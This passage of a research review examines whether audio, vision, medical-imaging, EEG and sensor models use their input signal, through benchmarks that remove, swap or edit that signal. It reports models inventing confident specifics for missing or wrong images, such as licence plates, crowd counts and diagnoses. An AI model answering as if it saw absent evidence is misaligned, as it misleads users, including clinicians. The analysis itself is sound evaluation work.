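A question counted as answerable from a fragment if a model got it right with at least one part of the audio, so models had several chances to guess correctly. Random guessing among four options would get at least one of five parts right 76% of the time. The real effect of guessing is probably smaller, because each model had answered all of these questions wrong without audio, and a model that learns nothing from a fragment may just repeat its wrong answer.

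Averaging accuracy over the parts avoids this problem. The figures for MMAU with recordings cut in half show a clear difference between kinds of sound:

| | Whole recording | Half | No audio | Audio's benefit kept with half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.5% | 65% |
| Other sounds | 72.8% | 68.3% | 47.2% | 82% |
| Music | 65.9% | 64.6% | 47.1% | 93% |

Half a piece of music is usually enough to identify its genre or instruments, while a spoken answer may occur only once. Even the larger loss for speech doesn't show that models combined information from both halves. If the answer were always in just one half, models would keep about 50% of the benefit on average across the two halves.

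### What a high score without the signal shows

If a model scores well without the signal, the text is enough to answer many of the questions, but the model may still use the signal when it has one. One MMAU question asks for the source of "the moo sound", and a model can answer "cow" without hearing anything. When it receives the recording, it might recognise the cow, rely on the word "moo", or use both, and its answer would be the same in each case.

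Researchers had the same argument about natural language inference. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a model could label correctly from one sentence and edited the other sentence so that the correct label changed. Models trained on both sentences could still use the edited one, even where it contradicted the clues in the unedited one. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tested more tasks and datasets and found that some models trained on the full input relied on such clues. A text-only baseline can't distinguish models that rely on these clues from models that don't.

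Zang and colleagues showed how much the result depends on the questions. On MuChoMusic, a multiple-choice test about music, text-only models scored up to 56.4%, and replacing the music with noise lowered most audio models' scores only slightly. Some of the wrong options were easy to rule out, such as "Rueful tune" in a question about which instrument starts the piece.

Zang and colleagues replaced the wrong options with ones that a text-only model considered likely, and kept the recordings, questions and correct answers. All four audio models they tested then scored above chance with the music and near or below chance with noise. The models could therefore get useful information from these recordings, which the original options had hidden. Because the new options were chosen to mislead a text-only model, a score near chance doesn't mean that the text has no influence. The result also doesn't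 show how much the models used the music when the original options made it unnecessary.

### Counting changed answers

When the audio was removed from MMAU questions, an average of 29.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 5.1% went from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by only 24 points, although about 34% of answers changed correctness. A change from one wrong answer to another is also evidence that the signal affected the output, but it doesn't change accuracy. The per-question score used by He and colleagues misses such changes because it subtracts correctness with silence from correctness with audio, which gives zero when both answers are wrong.

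A changed answer still needs a comparison, since repeated runs and silence can both change answers too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Changes*, built one by editing 600 artificial ten-second recordings. Each contained a target sound, an unrelated sound and background noise, and the models had to say which of two named sounds was present. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B:

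| Edit | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Replace the target with the other named sound | 73.2% |
| Replace the target with another recording of the same sound | 12.3% |
| Remove the unrelated sound | 5.5% |
| Replace the whole recording with silence | 44.4% |
| Apply the editing process without changing the sound | 0.6% |

Replacing a dog's bark with a different dog's bark takes the same editing as replacing it with a car horn, but doesn't change the correct answer. The 61-point difference between these two kinds of edit is therefore good evidence that the model's answers depended on what the sound was. For the two other models, the differences were 58 and 50 points.

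Silence changed far fewer answers than a different sound did, but the models may have depended on the recording just as much. When a question has two options, a model that has to guess will repeat its original answer about half the time, so silence would change only about 50% of answers even if the model depended completely on the audio.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the new answer named the inserted sound. It did in 74% to 82% of cases where the model had been right about both the original recording and the same-sound replacement. However, with only two options, any change from a correct answer must name the inserted sound, so this check would be more informative with a longer list. The task was also simple recognition, and the question gave no hint of the answer. The models may rely less on audio when the question does give hints.

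For speech, *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) describes a test that controls for wording. Each item has two recordings of the same words in different tones of voice, and a different reply is appropriate for each. A model that uses only the words therefore can't consistently choose the right reply for both.

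## Image models tested without the image

Researchers have tested image models without the image since the first large benchmarks for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about photographs. The 2015 VQA dataset came with baselines that received only the question. The better ones answered about half the questions correctly because the answers were predictable. Restrepo and colleagues give the example of models that answer "two" to any "how many" question.

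Later benchmarks were designed to make guessing less useful. VQA v2, released in 2017, pairs each question with two similar photographs that require different answers. A model that ignores the photograph answers the same way both times, so it can be right at most once per pair. MMMU-Pro instead starts from an existing set of college exam questions and leaves out those that text-only models could answer.

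A filter like this removes only the questions that models could answer at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the questions in a four-option version of MMMU-Pro without seeing any images, according to *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). The study also examines how models behave when an image is missing.

### Questions about images that do not exist

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions that refer to an image, and sent them to models with no image attached. The set has ten questions in each of 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds and circuit diagrams. GPT-5 judged the responses, and those that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty counted as "mirages". GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

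The answers were often specific. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, as benchmark prompts commonly do, raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

These tests used the developers' APIs. In the chat apps, the models detected the missing image more often, but that advantage disappeared when the prompt included "Number of attachments: 1".

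Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, again with nothing attached. Diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in its answers than normal results and refusals combined. The prompt may have contributed, since it stated that there was one attachment and asked for a final diagnosis.

Phantom-0 measures whether a model notices that an image is missing, but it can't measure what the model does with an image it receives. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, came closer to measuring this by attaching the wrong image. They took questions from ten benchmarks and paired each with the right image, another image from the same benchmark, an image from a different benchmark, or a black image. They tested 14 models, some newer than those in *Mirage*.

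They report mirages as a share of all inputs, including the valid quarter, so their highest possible rate is 75%. Dividing by 0.75 gives the share of mismatched or black images that a model answered about without expressing uncertainty:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to classify the image as well |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% |
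| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 99.6% | 79% |

The first column somewhat overstates the problem, because some questions can be answered from a mismatched image. "Is there fluid around the lungs?" makes sense for any chest X-ray, and a model that answers it from the wrong patient's X-ray is using the image it received. But same-benchmark swaps make up only a third of the mismatched and black images. Even if all the swaps were answerable and the models answered every one, Claude Opus 4.8 would still have answered confidently about at least 65% of the black and off-topic images, Kimi K3 about 88% and GPT-5.4 about 95%.

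In the second column, the prompt told the model to say whether the image was related to the question, unrelated or blank, and to give an answer. The first four models in the table classified 82% to 89% of all inputs correctly, so they must have used the image, and their low rates didn't come from rejecting everything. Their confident answers under the ordinary prompt therefore came largely from not checking whether the image fitted the question, or not mentioning that it didn't, rather than from being unable to tell. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision labelled most inputs as related even with this prompt.

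### Benchmark scores with the images removed

Asadi and colleagues then tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME are general benchmarks. The other three cover radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and medical exam questions (MedXpertQA-MM). The prompts stayed the same and didn't mention that anything was missing. Without the images or videos, the models retained 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

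These percentages include correct guesses. For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also give the number of questions answered correctly without images, which makes it possible to correct for chance (25% on MMMU-Pro and 20% on the other two):

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Retained | Retained above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
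| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

*Mirage* states that on every benchmark, every model's score without images was higher than the number of points it gained with them. By these figures, that is wrong for Gemini-3-Pro on the last two benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, for example, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

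Gemini-3-Pro, the newer of the two Gemini models, scored higher with images and lower without them on all three benchmarks. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, by contrast, tested eight open models on nine benchmarks and found that larger models depended less on the image, because their backbones could answer more from prior knowledge. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a newer model may differ in much more than size. Gemini-3-Pro may also have declined to answer more often when the image was missing.

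*Seeing Is Not Reasoning* also replaced images with short captions. In about a third of the combinations of model and benchmark, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the image. This suggests that many questions need only a rough description of the image. But a caption contains information from the image, which weakens the evidence that benchmarks barely need the image at all.

*MathSight* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL without any image outperformed both its multimodal variants and GPT-5 on university-level mathematics. The images also contributed less on harder problems. A written problem may already contain everything needed to solve it, in which case the result is weak evidence of how well a model reads diagrams.

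The wording of the prompt affects how well a model scores without the image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and that it should make its best guess, its accuracy was lower than when they removed the image without saying so. This happened on all three benchmarks they tried, and in 23 of the 30 subjects on MMMU-Pro. They conclude that a model in "mirage mode", answering as if it had the image, uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess, and that benchmark designers who filter questions by asking models to guess will therefore miss some that can be answered without the image.

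The practical warning holds for GPT-5.1, but the explanation is uncertain because the added sentences also asked the model to write out its reasons, which may have affected its answers in other ways. In audio tests, by contrast, Zang and colleagues had to tell text-only models to guess because they otherwise declined to answer. A careful tester would use both prompts and report the higher score.

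Memory of a benchmark may also help models answer without the image. When Gemini-3-Pro was tested without images, adding the benchmark's name to the prompt improved its accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the structure of these benchmarks, or some of their questions, during training.

In a broader stress test of medical benchmarks, Gu (2025) reports that leading systems could guess correctly with important inputs removed, yet changed their answers after small alterations to the prompt and gave convincing but flawed reasoning. The test covered six flagship models on six benchmarks, according to pslhub's *The illusion of readiness* (2025). *Nature Medicine* published what appears to be the final version in June 2026, and that month Topol (2026) named GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models. If small alterations to a prompt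 can change answers, researchers can't attribute the whole change to the missing image when a test also rewrites the prompt.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the images removed. On the private test set, it scored higher than every frontier multimodal model and more than 10% higher than the radiologists on average. Its written explanations sometimes looked just like the reference ones. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so its pretraining data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

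The result is strong evidence that a model can infer many of ReXVQA's answers from the wording of the questions and options. But the comparison with radiologists and frontier models was uneven, because the small model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and could learn which options tended to be correct. The result doesn't show that the frontier models relied on the same clues or ignored the X-rays.

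### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. Each model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then delete every question that at least one of the models got right, and compare the models with images on what remains. For GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, this left about a quarter of each benchmark:

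| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 67.1% | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 41.1% | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 15.4% | 22.1% | 23.2% |

The MMMU-Pro row is good evidence that these models use images. The 428 questions were chosen because all three models got them wrong without images, and with images the models got about 70% right. Because the models' answers are partly random, a second attempt would have corrected some errors even without images, but random guessing would reach only 25%.

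On MicroVQA, the models did about as well as guessing, even with images. The images may still have been useful to them, because B-Clean keeps the questions that all the models got wrong. This favours hard questions, questions with wrong answer keys, and questions whose text suggests the wrong option.

B-Clean also removes many questions that a model answered correctly only with the image. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the original MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 456 without, so it got at least 185 right only when it had the image. Only 37 of the questions it answered correctly with images remained after cleaning, so B-Clean removed at least 148 of those 185 because another model had answered them correctly without the image.

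Lucky guesses cause many of the deletions. If three models guess independently, the chance that at least one is right is 58% with four options (1 − 0.75³) and 49% with five. Deleting a question only if a model gets it right in several runs with the options reordered would keep more of the useful ones. Asadi and colleagues caution that scores on a cleaned benchmark are relative and hold only for the models used to clean it.

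### Changing an object in the photograph

All of these tests remove the image. Researchers can instead change the image's contents to test whether a model uses the image it is given. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing without Looking* with POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a photograph contains a particular object.

On POPE, replacing the whole photograph with a black image lowered accuracy from 94–98% to 50–57% in all seven models tested. Guessing would give 50%. These models clearly need the image, but randomly removing 75% of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about three points.

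The detailed results explain the 50%. They come from a version of the test that also allowed "unknown" as an answer. Given a black image, LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL3-8B and three sizes of Qwen3-VL never answered "yes", so most were right about nearly all the absent objects and wrong about all the present ones. "No" is a reasonable answer, since a black image does not contain a baseball glove. When the images were 75% noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%, but neither ever chose it for a black image. The other models seldom chose it for either kind of image.

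Lan and colleagues then edited photographs in which the object was present. They blacked out the object's exact outline, blacked out a rectangle around it, or had Gemini-3 replace it with a different object while keeping the rest of the scene. As *Seeing without Looking* explains in its supplement, automatic filtering and manual checks left 117 photographs for these swaps. This is how often each model still said that the original object was there:

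| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

The two blackout columns are hard to interpret. A black outline preserves the object's shape, and a person who saw a baseball player with a black rectangle over one hand might well say there was a glove behind it.

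Replacing the object is a clearer test because the correct answer becomes "no". The share of "yes" answers fell by 34 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and by 60 points or more in InternVL3 and the Qwen models, so all of them were sensitive to the object. They were still wrong about the new picture 27% to 63% of the time. Most of the models never said "yes" to a black image, so the wording of the question alone can't explain these errors. The surrounding scene probably biased the models toward answering "yes". They were using the image but missing details in it.

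Removing the image affected descriptions even more clearly. The AMBER benchmark checks which of a photograph's labelled objects a description mentions. LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned 49.4% of these objects when given the original photograph and 6.4% when given a black one. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 47.6% to 13.4%, and 95.5% of its descriptions of black images named at least one object that wasn't there.

### Swapping X-rays between patients

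*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods in one audit of eight open systems. The audit used 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most asking whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia. Five systems received both the X-ray and the question, two received only the question, and the eighth, RAD-DINO, received only the X-ray and used a simple classifier for each finding.

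For each question that a system answered correctly, the researchers replaced the X-ray first with one from a patient who had the same status for the finding, and then with one from a patient who had the opposite status, which reversed the right answer. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of a system's accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those whose right answer is "no". Any system that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

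| System | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, image needed | Answers changed, same status | Answers changed, opposite status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 72.2% | 66.0% | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 63.4% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 61.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
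| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 48.9% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | 55.3% | 53.0% | 0% | 0% |

(RAD-DINO answered only the questions about findings. The other text-only system, DeepSeek-R1-7B, scored 40.7%.)

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything, so it did not use the X-rays. Mistral-Small-4 changed some answers, but about as often when the finding's status stayed the same as when it changed, so its answers did not follow the finding. Gemma-4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5 did use the image. Each system's pattern was the same on X-rays from a second hospital dataset, CheXpert.

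Lotfinia and colleagues stress that the systems that use the image still kept about half their correct answers after an opposite-status swap. A system can keep an answer without relying on the text if it misreads the new X-ray. RAD-DINO, which had no text, kept 40% of its correct answers this way. Most of the answers that Gemma-4 kept could have the same cause.

Accuracy alone is a misleading measure of these systems. Without the X-rays, MedGemma-27B-text outscored two systems that had them. It scored 91.8% on a group of 452 questions where the finding was always present, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%.

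When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with noise or a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5 said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. Their accuracy was therefore misleading, because it depended only on how many of those questions had "no" as the right answer. When shown the cat, Gemma-4 usually declined to answer because there was no chest in the picture.

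Lotfinia and colleagues compared models with radiologists on 100 X-rays with a visible finding, blacking out a region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. One radiologist changed 38.4% of previously correct answers and another changed 13.3%. Gemma-4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5 fell between them, at 20.5% to 27.7%. A model that keeps its answer after this edit may therefore be using evidence outside the marked region, as the radiologists could.

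The radiologists were still clearly better at the task. On 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. On another 80 cases, all with the finding, three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, while LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering "yes".

### When a written report comes with the image

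Medical images often come with written notes. Restrepo and colleagues gave six open models (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2, Janus-Pro, Med-LLaVA and MedGemma) both images and text. The models had to decide whether each of 10,000 chest X-rays was normal, given the radiologist's report, and whether each of 2,000 eye scans showed glaucoma, given clinical notes. The researchers then replaced either the image or the text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis.

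Swapping the image had little effect on the answers, but they often reversed when the text was swapped. On chest X-rays, a text swap lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5 by more than 20 points, and over 60% of each model's answers went from right to wrong. Confidence also remained high for many of the wrong answers.

Restrepo and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards text, but a radiologist's report is an expert's reading of the same X-ray, so a model that reads X-rays poorly may do better to trust the report when the two disagree. The scoring counts this as an error because the correct answer after a text swap is still the original patient's diagnosis. Results like these show which input a model follows when its inputs conflict, but a model that follows the report may still use the X-ray when it has no report.

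The runs with only one input test that possibility more directly. Many of the models still worked reasonably well with only the text but did much worse with only the image, so for those models, poor reading of the images is at least part of the explanation.

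## Sensor, time-series and brain-signal models tested on noise

The clearest example of models not using their signal comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several groups had reported models that turned a person's EEG into the text they were reading. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested such models on random numbers instead of EEG and found that their scores hardly changed. Models that identify sleep stages or physical activities, by contrast, have done far worse on noise than on real recordings.

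### EEG-to-text models

Jo and colleagues tested a design that Wang and Ji published in 2022. In this design, an encoder processes the EEG recorded while a person looks at each word, and BART, a pretrained language model, generates a sentence from the encoder's output. The recordings came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles, and no test sentence appeared in the training set.

Earlier evaluations had used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous words at each step instead of the words it has generated. This is common when training language models, but in a test it means the model only has to predict one word at a time. After "It's not a particularly good film," a language model can predict "but" without any EEG. Someone who relied on the device to communicate couldn't supply the correct words.

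Jo and colleagues trained and tested the model on every combination of EEG and random numbers, with and without teacher forcing. They scored the output with several measures, including BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of its words that also occur in the correct sentence:

| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1 | BLEU-1 with teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
| EEG | noise | 13.87 | 39.34 |
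| noise | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
| noise | noise | 14.22 | 39.69 |

Training and testing a model on noise shows how well it can score just by learning what the sentences are usually like. BART scored slightly higher with noise in both stages than with EEG in both. The EEG-trained model also scored no lower when tested on noise, so it did not depend on its input even after training on real recordings. Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score in every row, which had hidden how poor the output was.

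Without teacher forcing, the output had little to do with what the person had read. For a lukewarm film review, the EEG model generated text about somebody's election to the House of Representatives in 1946, and the noise model generated text about somebody's degree from the University of Virginia. Such unrelated sentences can still score 14 on BLEU-1 because they share common words such as "the" and "of" with the review. With teacher forcing, the two models produced identical garbled versions of the review.

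Only T5, another language model, showed a hint of an effect. After training on EEG, its BLEU-1 score fell by about one point when the test input was noise, in both data mixtures that Jo and colleagues used. But T5 trained and tested on noise scored within 1.1 points of T5 trained and tested on EEG, and the scores have no error margins.

These results show that the models did not use the EEG, but they leave open whether EEG contains information about the words. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with eight models on the same reading data and again found no statistically significant difference between EEG and noise. They suspected that the data were the problem, because EEG varies from hour to hour even in one person, and the older recordings don't include the same person reading the same sentence repeatedly.

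They therefore recorded two people over eight days. The participants read a sentence, then silently recalled it word by word, and did this 4 or 16 times for each sentence. The models learned to produce a vector that matched a text encoder's vector for the sentence, instead of writing text. The average correlation between the two vectors was 0.09 to 0.17 with EEG, depending on the model, and 0.01 to 0.07 with noise.

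Zhang and colleagues may have reused noise scores from the older data, which would exaggerate the benefit of EEG. For every model, the published noise scores on the old and new data match to two decimal places, although the old sentences were English and the new ones Chinese. A model trained on noise can do little better than produce an average sentence vector, which fits best when the sentences are similar. The new sentences that participants repeated 16 times came from only two subject categories, so an average vector should fit them better than it fits the older mixture of film reviews and Wikipedia articles.

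Their direct comparison of recordings suggests that the recordings contain little information about the sentence, if any. On one measure of similarity, two recordings from the same person scored 3.5 to 3.8 points higher if they were made close together in time than if they were made on different days. Recalling the same sentence in both recordings, rather than different ones, added only 0.3 to 0.6 points. Between different people, recordings of the same sentence were slightly less similar than recordings of different sentences.

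The models still couldn't write the sentences. On the new data, the BART-based model's BLEU-1 was 14.4 with EEG and 14.2 with noise. Zhang and colleagues estimate that matching EEG to text as closely as current systems match two languages would take about 700 repetitions of each sentence, but this estimate extrapolates linearly far beyond their data and ignores diminishing returns. Their study confirms the failure on the older data and gives some support for recognising sentences from EEG, but it does not demonstrate usable EEG-to-text.

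### Sleep stages and physical activities

EEG works much better for identifying sleep stages. *LOTUS* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Lotus, a small model that identifies sleep stages from 30 seconds of single-channel EEG and activities such as walking or sitting from 2.56 seconds of accelerometer readings. During pretraining, the model also predicts the next patch of each series, which encourages it to track how the signal changes.

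Do and colleagues corrupted the input in three ways and tested the version with 270 million parameters:

| Input | Activity | Sleep stage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4% | 70.5% |
| Shuffled | 26.9% | 45.2% |
| Random noise | 26.5% | 45.2% |
| All zeros | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Always the commonest answer | 28.3% | 45.3% |

Without a usable signal, Lotus did about as well as a system that always gives the most common answer. Its lead over that baseline on the original data must therefore come almost entirely from the signal.

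Some of the fall in performance may be due to unfamiliar input rather than lost information. Do and colleagues describe the shuffle as reordering patches, each covering 0.64 seconds of the sleep data. This should leave many of the brain rhythms within each patch intact, yet it lowered performance as much as noise did.

A milder test supports their conclusion. They filtered out one frequency range at a time from the sleep recordings. Removing the slowest waves, from 0.5 to 4 cycles per second, lowered accuracy by 16.0 points, while removing any of three faster ranges lowered it by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Slow waves are the main sign of deep sleep, so a model that uses the right evidence should show this pattern. But slow waves also make up much of the signal's power, so removing them changes the signal more than removing any of the other three ranges.

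### Attention to a time series, and a test that requires it

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Lapras*, measured a model's attention to a time series when the model answers directly, writes out its reasoning first, or uses what they call latent reasoning. In latent reasoning, the model computes six intermediate vectors and feeds them back into itself without turning them into words. They distrust accuracy alone because a model can do well on multiple-choice questions by picking the option that sounds most likely.

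They took one example question and measured the share of attention that went to the series in ChatTS-7B:

| Layer | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.95% | 3.39% | 17.35% |
| Middle | 11.18% | 4.65% | 6.54% |
| Last | 0.72% | 0.27% | 1.21% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model writing out its reasoning neglects the series and relies on its own description. The figures fit this idea, but the length of the text could produce the same pattern, because each new word of reasoning can attend to all the earlier ones, which leaves less attention for everything else. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in their ChatTS measurements by excluding attention to generated words. The three columns also come from different kinds of token and from a single example, which may not be typical.

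One of the benchmarks in the same study gives better evidence. It consists of pairs of questions with identical wording and options but different series and different correct answers. As with the paired photographs in VQA v2, a model that ignores the signal can't score above 50%. These are the accuracies after training for each way of answering:

| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
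|---|---|---|---|
| ChatTS-7B | 66.5% | 61.9% | 69.3% |
| SLIP-1B | 50.9% | 62.2% | 67.3% |
| OpenTSLM-1B | 33.3% | 52.7% | 58.4% |
| ITFormer-0.5B | 48.9% | 48.9% | 49.5% |

If the test set contains only complete pairs, ChatTS-7B must have answered both questions correctly in at least 39% of them to score 69.3%. ITFormer-0.5B never scored above 50% in these three settings, so its scores are no evidence that it used the series. SLIP-1B also scored close to 50% when it answered directly, but it scored clearly above 50% with either kind of reasoning.

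Even this test has a flaw when applied to ChatTS, which, like OpenTSLM, puts some of the signal into the prompt as text. ChatTS's prompt includes each series' original scale and offset, and those numbers could reveal the answer. Replacing the signal tokens but keeping the numbers would show how much the numbers contribute.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models lose information when they describe a series in words. Replacing SLIP-1B's own description with a reference description raised its accuracy by about 22 points on the paired questions and 17 points on sleep stages. Some of this gain may come from leaked answers, because another language model wrote the references with access to the correct answer.

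### Signal encoders compared with readings typed as text

*LENS* (Xu, Pillai and colleagues, 2025) compared passing sensor readings through a signal encoder with typing them into the prompt as digits, using phone and smartwatch data from 258 people with major depression. Both versions used the same language model and training examples. Given the previous four hours of heart rate, steps, location and other readings, each had to describe the symptoms a person had reported, either one at a time or in a summary. Each example took about 15,800 tokens with typed readings and about 930 with the encoder.

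| | With encoder | Typed readings |
|---|---|---|
| Single symptoms, match with reference wording (ROUGE-L) | 0.603 | 0.172 |
| Summaries, match with reference wording (ROUGE-L) | 0.410 | 0.390 |
| Summaries, correct symptoms and severity | 0.601 | 0.583 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the encoder is essential, mainly because of the first row. But ROUGE-L measures shared wording, and they give no severity score for the typed version on single symptoms. An untrained model with typed readings had an even lower ROUGE-L on these questions (0.142), yet its severity score was 0.665, not far below the encoder version's 0.732. The large ROUGE-L gap may therefore have little to do with how well the models used the readings. On summaries, which have both kinds of score, the encoder's advantage was small.

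Swapping the sensor data between participants also changed the summaries' content more than their wording. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, stayed almost the same (0.410 and 0.408), while the score for symptoms and severity fell from 0.601 to 0.480. The model did use the sensor data, but a wording score alone would not have shown this.

All the participants had depression, and the scoring gives 0.75 points for a severity one step off and 0.25 for two steps off, so a description of a typical patient would get a lot of credit for anyone in the study. The remaining 0.480 therefore does not mean that the model could infer 80% of a patient's condition without the sensors.

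Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *QuAnTS*, tested typed readings on questions about human movement. Each 16-second series gives the positions of 24 joints while a simulated person performs four actions, and a question might ask which action came last. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different parts of the input:

| Input | Yes/no | Three options | Open answers (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 64.5% | 33.3% | 0.21 |
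| Series only | 49.2% | 33.3% | 0.11 |
| Question and series | 62.9% | 34.0% | 0.88 |
| Question and a written description of the actions | 99.1% | 99.98% | 0.94 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed close to the 33.3% expected from guessing when the series was added, and the model did slightly better on yes/no questions without the series. The last row rules out unanswerable questions as the cause.

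Divo and colleagues describe the question-only results as close to guessing and conclude that the questions contain no shortcuts. This holds for the multiple-choice questions, but the wording of the yes/no questions must contain some clues. The test set has about 5,000 yes/no questions, and a question-only accuracy of 64.5% is far above what luck could produce on that many.

The open answers are puzzling because the model needed both the question and the series to do well. A language model graded these answers, and its grades agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 200. But the answers matched the reference wording much better than those of the model that received a written description (ROUGE scores of 0.82 versus 0.34), and a model with less direct information would not normally do better. Swapping the series between recordings would help show whether the movement data produced these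 answers.

### When the text goes unused

Models can also ignore the text and rely on the signal. In *PhysioBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on ECGs, EEGs, sleep recordings and photoplethysmograms (PPGs), which measure blood flow with light. They used pretrained signal encoders and added a small network to combine the signal with the question and answer options. These systems choose an answer from a list instead of generating text, so the results may not carry over to multimodal language models.

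Removing the question usually changed the scores only a little, although the effect varied between models. Replacing it with a question about a different task lowered scores sharply for every kind of signal except EEG. If Li and colleagues had only removed the question, they might have concluded that the systems barely used it. Without the question, the systems could probably infer the task from the answer options, since a list of sleep stages makes the task obvious. A wrong question gives the system misleading information that conflicts with the options. The EEG data included only two tasks, so there was little for the question to clarify.

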